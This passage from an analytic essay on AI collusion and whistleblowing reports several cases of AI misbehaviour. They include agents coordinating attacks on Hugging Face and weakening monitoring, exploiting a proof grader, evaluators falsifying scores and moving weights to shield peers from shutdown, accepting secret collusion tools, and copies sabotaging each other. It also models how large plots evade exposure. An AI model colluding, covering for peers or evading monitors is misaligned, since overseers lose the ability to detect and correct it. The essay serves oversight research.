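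The result is evidence against expecting AIs to betray each other on principle, since many of these agents knew that the attack was wrong and told no one. It is weaker evidence about betrayal from self-interest, because OpenAI had not offered the agents a reward for reporting or threatened to punish them for staying silent. In the monitor's decision rule, r and c were therefore both roughly zero, and a self-interested agent would stay silent if it saw any chance of benefiting from the attack. The result is also weak evidence about monitors, because none of the agents had the job of watching the others. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses for its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Monitoring can also fail without any cooperation from the monitor. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during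 separate coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

### How the attack ended

The busiest part of the attack lasted less than a day. It began at about 04:40 on 11 July, when an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Sol had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They think some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing many of them running out of budget at once.

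Activity fell sharply afterwards. The attack had also become less attractive, because the agents had found nothing that helped them fool the scorer. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs its test required it to break into. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, having noticed many simultaneous break-in attempts, some of them clumsy. ETN reports that this pattern quickly made it clear that the attackers were not ordinary human hackers. Some agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked and told the board. Others decided to wait in case the problem was temporary.

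After being locked out, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued their misconduct until 19 July, according to ITWeb, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting them down. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that later period, but they found no sign that the agents had achieved their main aim by 13 July. The agents had not found a general way to satisfy the imagined scorer or to erase the evidence that they had seen the flags.

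The attack shows that AI instances can organise themselves quickly and keep working together for several days. It is weaker evidence of whether they could keep going after a serious setback, because humans may have ended most of the runs without meaning to stop an attack. Losing so many coordinators at once hurt the group, but the remaining agents were still developing new methods on 13 July, including the signatures, and a later group found the board and began using signatures too.

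### Weeks of cooperation on a public wiki

Another incident suggests that agents can cooperate for longer when their messages stay available. In September 2026, the website collusion.wiki published an analysis of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public wikis, mainly a little-used German-language one. The posts carried more than 3,700 different agent names. The agents could apparently read the internet for a research task but were not supposed to post to it.

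The agents had to answer a series of factual questions, with as little as about a minute for the later ones. Many got questions that other agents had already seen, so they could cheat by sharing the questions and answers. The first agents posted useful links on the wiki on 24 May. On 16 June, large numbers began to work together openly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. When an administrator started deleting their pages, one agent made a backup that would last longer.

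The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but circumstantial. Many of them used names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of their edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the pages on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. collusion.wiki concludes that OpenAI probably intervened, and considers these agents a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

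The wiki was in use for weeks, although each agent probably needed it for only one task. An agent could use answers left by earlier agents, even if those agents were no longer running. A shared wiki could therefore help a takeover attempt last longer than any of the instances involved. The public record does not include the agents' private reasoning, so it cannot show whether any of them objected or considered reporting the others.

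### Cooperation with nothing to divide

In both incidents, the agents could share what they sought without losing anything. One agent's success on ExploitGym did not make another fail, and a general way to cheat would have helped hundreds of them at once. An answer on the wiki was as useful to the tenth agent that read it as to the first. In the monitor's decision rule, this means that each agent's gain from success, w, did not shrink as more agents joined.

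AIs with opposed long-term aims would have to divide what they won and worry about whether their agreement would last. The ExploitGym agents didn't have this worry, because each expected to stop running soon after it submitted its answer, and none could use the others' help to gain lasting power over them.

Opposed aims would also make sharing information riskier. When an agent posted on the board a way into Hugging Face's servers, the others could more easily help with its problem. In a takeover attempt, an AI that told a rival about a similar discovery might help the rival win control of the world, or give it something to report to humans.

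The July attack is more relevant to copies that share a single long-term aim, because they could cooperate in much the same way as these agents did. But it doesn't show that the internal model's instances had such an aim. They may have cooperated so well only because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test.

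## Whether AIs report one another in experiments

Apparently none of the agents in the July attack told a human about it, but nobody had asked them to watch each other, and they had no obvious way to report it. In an experiment, researchers can give AIs a complaints channel or the job of judging another AI. Four studies from 2026 show how AIs behave in situations like these, and the results conflict. In one, about a quarter of the agents protested when others cheated. In another, AIs falsified their reports to keep a company from shutting down a peer. The misconduct in all four was much less serious than a takeover attempt, so the studies are better evidence of what makes an AI report another than of how often one would report a takeover attempt.

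### Agents that protested against cheating

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate and found some of them cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which they published in September 2026, describes what happened. The technology site tbreak reports that all the agents had the same weights and core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen persona as a specialist in some area of mathematics.

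The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the grader accepted. They also had a feedback channel, which they believed went to the organisers. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect it and give the submission no credit.

In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the grader. The grader checked that Lean accepted the file, that the wording of the theorem had not changed, and that the file contained none of four forbidden commands. But it let agents define their own notation, so prover-theta could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the same wording state something trivially true, like proving that 2 + 2 = 5 by declaring "5" to be another name for 4.

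Agents looking in the library for good techniques then found the fake proofs and worked out how to copy them. The group "solved" all 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes.

Paglieri and colleagues found that 9% of the agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation and another 5% did so after first refusing. They classed 24% as whistleblowers. The other 62% never noticed, so they were not choosing to stay silent. Among the agents that knew about the cheating, about 63% opposed it and 37% joined in.

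Many of the whistleblowers did more than decline to cheat. An agent called prover-beta checked the library, warned three others privately, filed formal complaints and announced in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho built a test file, confirmed that the trick worked and chose not to use it. It then posted a public warning, sent the organisers a bug report and quit. Others proposed repairs to the grader, and *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) notes that some of these agents had taken part in the cheating. The 24% includes agents that warned their peers or staged a boycott as well as those that complained to the organisers, so the share that tried to reach a human may be smaller.

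None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the feedback channel until the run ended, and the agents could not remove fake proofs from the library or penalise the cheats. tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to read the complaints, check them and suspend the grader. Similarly, a monitor that reported the copied passwords in the running example would achieve little if the company took a day to read its message.

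The whistleblowers may have acted partly from self-interest. Once an agent submitted an accepted proof, the problem closed to everyone else, so the cheats were taking credit that honest agents might have earned. One whistleblower, prover-phi, demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems, which would have given it another chance. Under the monitor's decision rule, such an agent gains by reporting (r) and has no share in the winnings (w), so it should report even if it has no principles.

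Self-interest explains prover-rho's behaviour less well. An agent stuck on a problem had little to lose by cheating, since the threatened penalty was no credit for that problem and it was going to get none anyway. Prover-rho knew the trick worked but gave up the credit. It may have feared some worse penalty or objected to cheating as such.

Competition gave agents a reason to complain, but it also pushed some of them to cheat. One agent that had taken the warning seriously saw fake proofs pass and decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete honestly and gave up after cheating agents repeatedly beat it to a problem.

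Paglieri and colleagues contrast their agents with groups that coordinated through hidden channels and showed little internal dissent. They think the public library spread the trick but also let honest agents see the fraud. This may be part of the explanation, but the agents in the July attack could also use their message board to follow what their peers were doing. A more obvious difference is that each of those agents could benefit from the others' discoveries, whereas the mathematicians lost problems to the cheats. The researchers saw the same split between cheats and whistleblowers in independent runs, so it is less likely to be a fluke, but it may be specific to this model and task.

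### Evaluators that protect the AI they are judging

A monitor is responsible for checking others' work, but the mathematicians were not. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put AIs in a position much closer to a monitor's. They gave a model a routine task at a fictional company, and the result would decide whether the company shut down another AI, its peer. They did not instruct the model to protect the peer. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that many companies are beginning to use some agents to supervise and assess others.

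The same group describes its scenarios in the supplement to a later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. In one, the model scored 20 of the peer's answers. Company policy was to shut down any agent that averaged below a threshold, typically 80%, and the peer's answers deserved less than that. In another version, the model could also switch off the shutdown mechanism in a settings file. In a third scenario, the model had to move files off a server that the company was about to retire. The policy was to move only files updated in 2025 or later, and the peer's weights dated from 2024, so they would be lost if the model followed the policy. The researchers counted moving them anyway as misconduct.

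Some models might grade generously or carelessly. To allow for this, the researchers also had each model score the answers without mentioning a shutdown, and counted only the difference. If a model gave the peer a passing score in 60% of runs when the peer's survival was at stake and in 10% when it was not, its rate of misrepresentation would be 50%. This helps to distinguish an evaluator that covers for its peer from one that misses the mistakes.

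All eight models protected their peers in some way, at rates that reached 99% but varied with the model, the type of misconduct and the peer's past behaviour. The models from American companies were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The others were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Most or all of these models now have successors.

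The model learned about this past behaviour from a file summarising 47 rounds of games that tested whether the two AIs trusted each other. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The models did more to protect cooperative peers, but also protected some that had treated them badly. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism nearly every time for a cooperative peer. Second-hand accounts differ on how often it did so for an uncooperative one. The Slop's *AI models deceive protect their own kind* gives 35% and Lifeboat Foundation's *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives 15%.

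As evaluators, the models had no obvious selfish reason to prefer a false report to a true one. The company offered them no share in anything the peer might gain, and an uncooperative peer was unlikely to help them in return. They behaved more as if they cared what happened to the peer.

In the monitor's decision rule, this kind of concern has the same effect as a larger share of the winnings. If the monitor attaches a value s to the agent's survival, and the company will shut the agent down whenever it discovers the attempt, the monitor reports when

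r > p·(w + s) − (1 − p)·c

With the earlier figures (r = 8, w = 50 and c = 5), a monitor with no concern for the agent stays silent once the chance of success, p, passes about 24%. If s is 20, that threshold falls to 13/75, or about 17%. Concern for the agent makes only a modest difference because an attempt that is likely to fail will probably get the agent shut down whether or not the monitor reports it. By contrast, Potter and colleagues' evaluators had nothing to gain or lose themselves, and a false report would almost certainly save the peer, so even slight concern could be enough to produce one. Their rates of protecting peers may therefore overstate how often a monitor would protect an agent whose attack looked hopeless.

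The peer's offence was also minor. In most versions it had only performed badly or lost money. In one variant, the company classed some of the peer's answers as harmful, but the researchers used harmless content about the colour red as a stand-in. An evaluator that spares an incompetent peer might still report one that steals passwords.

### Whether the models were loyal to other AIs

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, tested five of the models on the parts of the study with the clearest results. The replicators generally found the same pattern, with more protection for peers that had been more cooperative. They ran each combination of model, scenario and peer 50 times, which is enough to show a large difference but not to measure a rate precisely. A measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

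Their figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points in some cases. Potter and colleagues also reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup and got different results from those they had published. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The near-100% rate for switching off the shutdown mechanism comes from this model, so it is an unreliable guide to what models in general would do.

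The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across the four models tested, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AIs. This suggests that the models were not siding with AIs against humans. They may have been reluctant to harm any colleague, or have attributed feelings to the AI peer that it did not have. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, openly refused tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical. A company can give a refused job to another evaluator, but it may never learn that a score is false.

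A monitor might give the company a false report about an agent out of sympathy or because the two share aims, and these motives call for different remedies. If the monitor wants the same takeover as the agent, the company needs a monitor with other aims. If it is reluctant to get a colleague shut down, the company might instead keep the two from working together beforehand, or promise that an unfavorable report will lead to an investigation rather than a shutdown. Neither the original study nor the replication tested such a promise.

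The replicators had a language model classify Kimi K2.5's private reasoning in runs where it had moved its peer's weights. In 99% of these runs, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged that moving the weights conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for doing it anyway. When the replicators let models reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more often, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did so less often.

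Training may also change how a model protects a peer without making it less inclined to do so. The replicators tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. Its combined rate of misconduct stayed between about 15% and 18%, but the part from moving weights fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, while the part from behaving better when it thought the company was watching rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that counted only moved weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem. This result comes from one small model, however, and in another family, Qwen3.5, the larger models generally protected their peers less than the smaller ones did.

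Some features of the scenarios may have encouraged the models. The instructions pointed them to a memory file that contained little except the relationship with the peer, which could have suggested that the relationship was supposed to matter. The instructions also told the models they did not need permission to complete the task. In another scenario, the company asked the model to clear a server by deleting files but did not forbid copying them elsewhere first. A cautious human employee might well have saved a very large file that looked important.

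Potter's group addressed several of these objections in its later paper. It reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 working on real servers. In 16 runs, the agents inspected the weights file and found that it was almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they also found the script that faked its size. The researchers noticed no major change in behaviour as a result. They also ran versions in which the agents were explicitly told not to move the weights, and others in which a customer database replaced the weights. The database comparison is useful because a model that rescued the database as often as the weights would seem to be careful with valuable files in general.

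In another test, the model had room to save either the peer's weights or a file belonging to a human it trusted equally, but not both. Some models avoided the choice by moving company files to make room for both. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company was required to keep. Making room for both again looks more like reluctance to let any partner down than loyalty to AIs, though deleting the archive would have harmed the company.

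### Offers of a secret alliance

Potter and colleagues' evaluators had nothing to gain by covering for a peer. AIs that collude in a takeover attempt would presumably expect to gain something at others' expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave AIs that kind of incentive by offering them a chance to cheat together in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, say what the cards are, and risk elimination if the next player catches them lying. In Cleanup, players compete to pick apples but have to keep a shared river clean or the apples stop growing.

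During the game, an AI could accept a secret tool, either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint for the two of them. The AI was told plainly that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. They often acknowledged that the tools were unfair, but this took little insight because the offer had just described them as unfair. The researchers ran the games with four small models, and the allies coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead. In Liar's Bar, for example, partners could let each other's bluffs pass and challenge only the outsiders.

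Some of the models may have accepted because they had instructions to score as highly as possible. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven of the eight open models still accepted nearly everything.

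Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the openly unfair offer. But when the researchers described the same tools in neutral terms, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. An AI recruiting others for a takeover attempt would have no reason to describe its plan as unfair, so a model's refusal of an honestly labelled offer is weak evidence that it would refuse to join such an attempt.

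Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals still blocked most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 sought. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, so only 3% and 5% of those accepted offers led to an alliance. A plot that needs a particular accomplice can likewise fail if that accomplice refuses. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been objecting to collusion, since it also refused two tools that were equally available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B accepted those two tools every time, so its refusals of other tools are easier to read as an objection to unfairness.

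A model that refused to join could not warn the other players or tell a human, so the experiment shows which AIs refused but not which of them would have betrayed the plot. It also used games in which players are supposed to take advantage of opponents, and the victims were other AIs that lost only points.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

AIs in direct conflict have more reason to expose each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers set three copies of one Claude model to work on the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, for four hours each time.

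The copies quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. Some disguised their own malicious code as another copy's work. Although they had the same weights, they acted as separate parties once their instructions were incompatible, whereas the July agents had all wanted the same kind of thing.

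The fighting ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, whereas in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or not at all. In many of the runs that ended well, the copies realised that the others were following different instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In effect, they reported their own misconduct and the others'. They also had a practical reason to do so, because a human could tell them which language to use.

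Some of the truces were reached without a human. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a competition to see which language gave the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. The losers had abandoned their users' instructions because of a deal no user had approved. This is some evidence against relying on conflicting aims to keep AIs from cooperating, at least when the aims matter as little to them as a choice of programming language.

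Copies that had locked the others out sometimes gave up that advantage to reach a truce, although the earlier argument about broken promises implies that the stronger party would keep its advantage. But the winner here gained only a finished task, and its training may have taught it to be considerate to colleagues. Neither factor would necessarily restrain an AI that had a chance to control the world.

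Anthropic's researchers also tried a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, similar reasoning led agents to settle on the same strategy and defect at the same moment, which left them all worse off. This was contrary to the hope that near-duplicates would see the benefit of cooperating.

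### Why some report and others cover up

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why the agents behaved so differently.

| | Interests | Way to report | What the AIs could see | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind's mathematicians** | Competed for credit | A feedback channel that nobody was reading | All accepted proofs | A little time |
| **Potter and colleagues' evaluators** | Had nothing at stake | The evaluation itself | The peer's work and past behaviour | None to the evaluator, but the peer would be shut down |
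| **Zeng and Rudzicz's players** | Allies gained at the others' expense | None | The secret offer | Could not report, but lost the advantage by refusing |
| **Anthropic's programmers** | Had incompatible instructions | Notes asking for a human | Traces of each other's work | A pause in their own task |

AIs seem more likely to report one another when their interests conflict. The mathematics agents that complained were losing problems to the cheats, and the programming agents that asked for a human could not finish while the others kept undoing their work. In the July attack and in Potter and colleagues' scenarios, the AIs lost nothing by staying silent. But nobody has repeated the mathematics experiment with a rule that lets every agent earn credit for the same problem. If whistleblowing disappeared under that rule, rivalry would be the likely reason agents had reported the cheats, but if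 it continued, principle would look more important.

A reporting channel also seems to help, but it is not enough. Some of the mathematicians used one without prompting, while the July agents had no obvious equivalent. Potter and colleagues' evaluators, however, could have reported the truth by doing their job, and they often chose not to. The prospect of being checked may matter more. In one of the study's scenarios, some models were more honest when they believed the company would review their decisions and might retrain or replace them. A company could encourage such honesty by checking some of its monitors' verdicts at random, provided the monitors knew about the checks and could not tell which verdicts would be checked.

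The evidence is strongest on what happens to the AI that gets reported. Potter and colleagues compared evaluations that differed only in whether a shutdown was threatened, so the threat probably caused the extra inflation in scores. Nobody had told the mathematicians that the organisers would shut down a cheater. The whistleblowers were asking only that the cheater lose its credit, and they might have been less willing to complain if the penalty had been worse. If so, severe punishment could make AIs less likely to report their peers, even as it deterred some from offending. This would complicate the usual argument for penalties, but no experiment has varied the punishment while keeping the misconduct the same.

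Differences between models don't fully explain whether AIs report one another. All the mathematicians ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet some cheated and others protested. The same model also moved a peer's weights against instructions in Potter's later experiments. An AI that has exposed wrongdoing in one setting may therefore cover for a peer in another, so a company cannot choose a "whistleblowing" model and assume it will report.

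A monitor may also fail to report misconduct because it doesn't recognise it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents that set prices, describes DeepSeek-R1 agents that colluded even when instructed not to. The researchers could also push the agents towards collusion or competition in ways that another language model could not detect by reading the agents' reasoning. The cheating in the mathematics experiment was much easier to recognise, because anyone who opened a fake proof could see that it contained no mathematics, but most of the agents never opened one.

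None of the four studies offered a reward for reporting or put an AI in the position of the monitor in the running example, which has clear evidence of a serious attack, expects a share of the gains if it keeps quiet, and believes that a human will read its report. The proposals for leniency and bounties therefore remain untested on the kind of AI they are meant to influence.

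## How the number of AIs involved changes the chance of exposure

A takeover attempt may be hard to keep secret when many AIs know of it, even if each one is very unlikely to report it. The difficulty depends largely on whether the AIs decide separately and whether humans act on the reports they receive. Simple arithmetic can show how much these factors matter, but it can't give the real chance of exposure, because nobody knows how often AIs would report a real attempt.

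### If each AI decides independently

Suppose n AIs know of an attempt and each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so the probability that all of them stay silent is

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance that each AI reports (q) | 10 AIs all silent | 100 AIs all silent | 700 AIs all silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| **1%** | 90% | 37% | 0.09% |
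| **5%** | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If each AI independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, every 69 extra AIs halve the chance that none of them does. This counts only AIs that understand what is happening. If plotters split an attack into tasks that each look harmless, hundreds of AIs could take part while only a few knew enough to report it.

Grimes (2016) uses similar arithmetic in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that large human conspiracies soon fail. He used three exposed scandals to estimate how often people leak. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as conspirators and assumed that the programme had at least a 50% chance of exposure by then. This gave each person about a 4 in a million chance of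 leaking per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure.

Counting everyone at the agency probably makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes acknowledges that using only conspiracies that came to light makes them look worse. His formula also caps the average at one exposure per year, however many people are involved, so it understates the risk for very large groups.

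Plotters therefore have to decide whether another member is worth the risk. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a coup's strength comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra people add nothing by themselves. For AIs, the equivalent would be access to important systems. Suppose an attempt that stays secret has a 40% chance of success with 20 AIs and 60% with 100. If each AI has a 1% chance of informing (q = 1%), the smaller group succeeds about 33% of the time and the larger one 22%, because the larger group is much more likely to include an informer. At q = 0.1%, the larger group succeeds about 54% of the time and the smaller one 39%.

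### When the AIs' choices are linked

Copies of one model probably would not decide independently whether to report a takeover attempt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training has produced a model whose instances would never report an attempt, and a 50% chance that each instance would report with probability 2%. The average chance that an instance reports is 1%, but the chance that 700 instances all stay silent is about 50%, compared with 0.09% if each independently had a 1% chance of reporting. The company would receive either no reports or about 14. Running 7,000 copies would leave the chance of silence at about 50%, since extra copies of a model that never reports would not report either.

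When AIs share an unknown tendency to report, the chance that none of them will report is higher than the average reporting rate suggests. A company can reduce this effect by using different models. If the 700 AIs were split equally among five model families, and the families' tendencies were independent, the chance of silence would fall from 50% to about 4%. The benefit would be smaller if the developers had trained their models in similar ways.

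The plotters may also know more than the company about how their copies would behave, because each can predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. The company might think there is a 50% chance that every copy would stay silent, while a plotter is fairly sure that none would talk.

### Reports that humans ignore

A report exposes a takeover attempt only if somebody acts on it. Suppose each of 700 AIs independently has a 1% chance of reporting the attempt, but the company acts on only one report in ten because it assumes that most are false alarms. Each AI then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the attempt, and the chance that none of them does is about 50%, compared with 0.09% if the company acted on every report.

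This assumes that each report has an independent chance of prompting action, which another of Grimes's scandals suggests is not always true. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about unsound forensic methods, and they ignored him. If each letter had had an independent 10% chance of success, even 50 letters would all have failed only about 0.5% of the time. His superiors probably had the same reasons for ignoring each letter.

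If a company has a 90% chance of dismissing every report of a certain kind, recruiting more informers will achieve little, because the plot has a 90% chance of surviving even if all 700 AIs report it. The company would do better to send reports to several people who judge them separately, including some outside the team that runs the agents. More whistleblowers would not have helped in the DeepMind mathematics experiment, because nobody was reading the complaints.

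Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. He fits the FBI case to this assumption by counting the years of ignored letters as part of the conspiracy's lifetime. That is reasonable for estimating how long the scandal stayed hidden from the public, but it leaves out whether anyone inside the organization will listen to a warning, which is what matters most to a company with AI monitors.

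### What the observed rates imply

The July attack on Hugging Face allows a rough estimate of q, since about 1,200 agents used the message board and none is known to have reported the attack to a human. When something has not happened in n independent trials, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit of its rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻³, or about 5%. For 1,200 agents, the limit is 0.25% per agent.

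If each AI had a 0.25% chance of reporting a plot, a group of 700 would all stay silent only about 17% of the time. The absence of reports in July therefore would not show that such a large plot was safe from exposure, even if the agents had been independent. To keep the risk of exposure below 5%, each of the 700 AIs would need a reporting rate below about 0.007%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would require observing about 41,000 independent AIs with no reports.

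But the agents were not independent, since most were copies of one model and all used the same board. If their behaviour amounted to ten independent decisions, the upper limit would be about 26%, which is too high to be informative. Some agents on the board may also not have known enough about the attack to report it. Counting only the 700 attackers would raise the limit to about 0.43%, even if they were independent.

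The mathematics experiment suggests a much higher rate, since Paglieri and colleagues classed 24% of their agents as whistleblowers. If each of 20 AIs independently reported at that rate, all 20 would stay silent only 0.4% of the time. About 63% of the agents that noticed the cheating opposed it, and at that rate five AIs would all stay silent less than 1% of the time. Both rates may overstate how often AIs would report to humans, because they include agents that only warned their peers.

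Neither rate can be applied to a takeover attempt. The July agents had no obvious way to report and no reward for it, while the mathematicians had a way to report and were rivals of the cheats. Both cases also involved cheating on a task, whereas an AI that kept quiet about a takeover attempt might expect to gain far more if the attempt succeeded, or lose far more if it failed. Plotters would also choose whom to tell. If they approached only AIs that seemed unlikely to report, the reporting rate among those AIs could be far below the model's average.

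### How one AI's choice can change the rest

The calculations so far treat each AI's choice as fixed in advance. In practice, an AI might join an attempt because others have joined, or abandon it because one of them has exposed it.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes this kind of process with a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots because no one else will join a single rioter.

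In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold no higher than x, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot ends with about 4 people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because slightly more people are willing to join when few others have. A developer that knew only its AIs' average behavior could therefore be badly wrong about what a large group would do.

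A takeover attempt could spread in a similar way, and a public betrayal could reverse it. Imagine two groups of ten AIs. In the first, the thresholds for joining are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. In the second, they are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Suppose a monitor's public report raises every threshold by 2, and an AI drops out if the number of others still taking part falls below its threshold.

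| | No report | Report after one AI joins | Report after four AIs join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | All ten join | All drop out | All drop out |
| **Second group** | All ten join | All drop out | All ten join |

In the first group, the first four AIs to join now have thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each sees three others taking part, so the two with thresholds of 4 and 5 drop out. The remaining two each see only one other, so they drop out too. In the second group, the first four have thresholds of 2, 3, 3 and 3. Three others are enough for all of them, so they carry on and the rest soon join. An early report stops both groups' attempts, but a later one stops only the first group's.

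An AI that has already helped with an attempt may not be able to drop out safely, because humans could still punish it. This is another argument for leniency, since a participant that can leave without losing everything is more likely to do so when a report makes the attempt look less likely to succeed.

Thresholds can also explain why AIs that disapprove of an attempt might stay silent. If each of 100 AIs would report it only after seeing another do so, nobody reports. A special reward for the first informer could end this silence by making at least one AI willing to go first.

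Copies of one model may have similar thresholds for joining an attempt, which could make it harder for one to start but easier for it to spread once enough copies have joined. Their thresholds would still vary somewhat because the copies have different tasks and contexts. For example, a copy stuck on an impossible task might be more willing to start an attempt than one that is doing well.

### Why silence can hide opposition

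Humans have often misjudged how secure a government was because its opponents were hiding their views. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, had privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people publicly support a government they dislike while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. A small event that makes the opposition look stronger can lead a few people to speak openly, which encourages others to follow.

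Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) later applied the theory to the East European revolutions of 1989. It argues that people who hid their hostility gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility" and misled even themselves about the chance of a successful uprising.

Misaligned AIs that behaved well only because human control looked secure could similarly turn against it quickly. But an attempted takeover could have the same weakness, since AIs that went along with it because everyone else seemed to support it might abandon it as soon as one objected openly. The agents that privately doubted the July attack may have cared too little to act, or more of them might have spoken up after a public objection that others supported.

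Kuran's theory explains joining an attempt better than reporting one. He assumes that people ignore the effect of their own choice on whether the government survives, because that effect is tiny. This may be true of one agent among 700 attackers, but not of a monitor that could stop the attempt with a single report. Such a monitor might report the attempt even if every other AI supported it, provided the monitor cared enough about the outcome.

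### When expected success makes itself true

Coups are a closer comparison for AIs that could decide whether an attempt succeeds. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*. He treats coups as coordination games, in which people want to choose the same side as everyone else. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They supported the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

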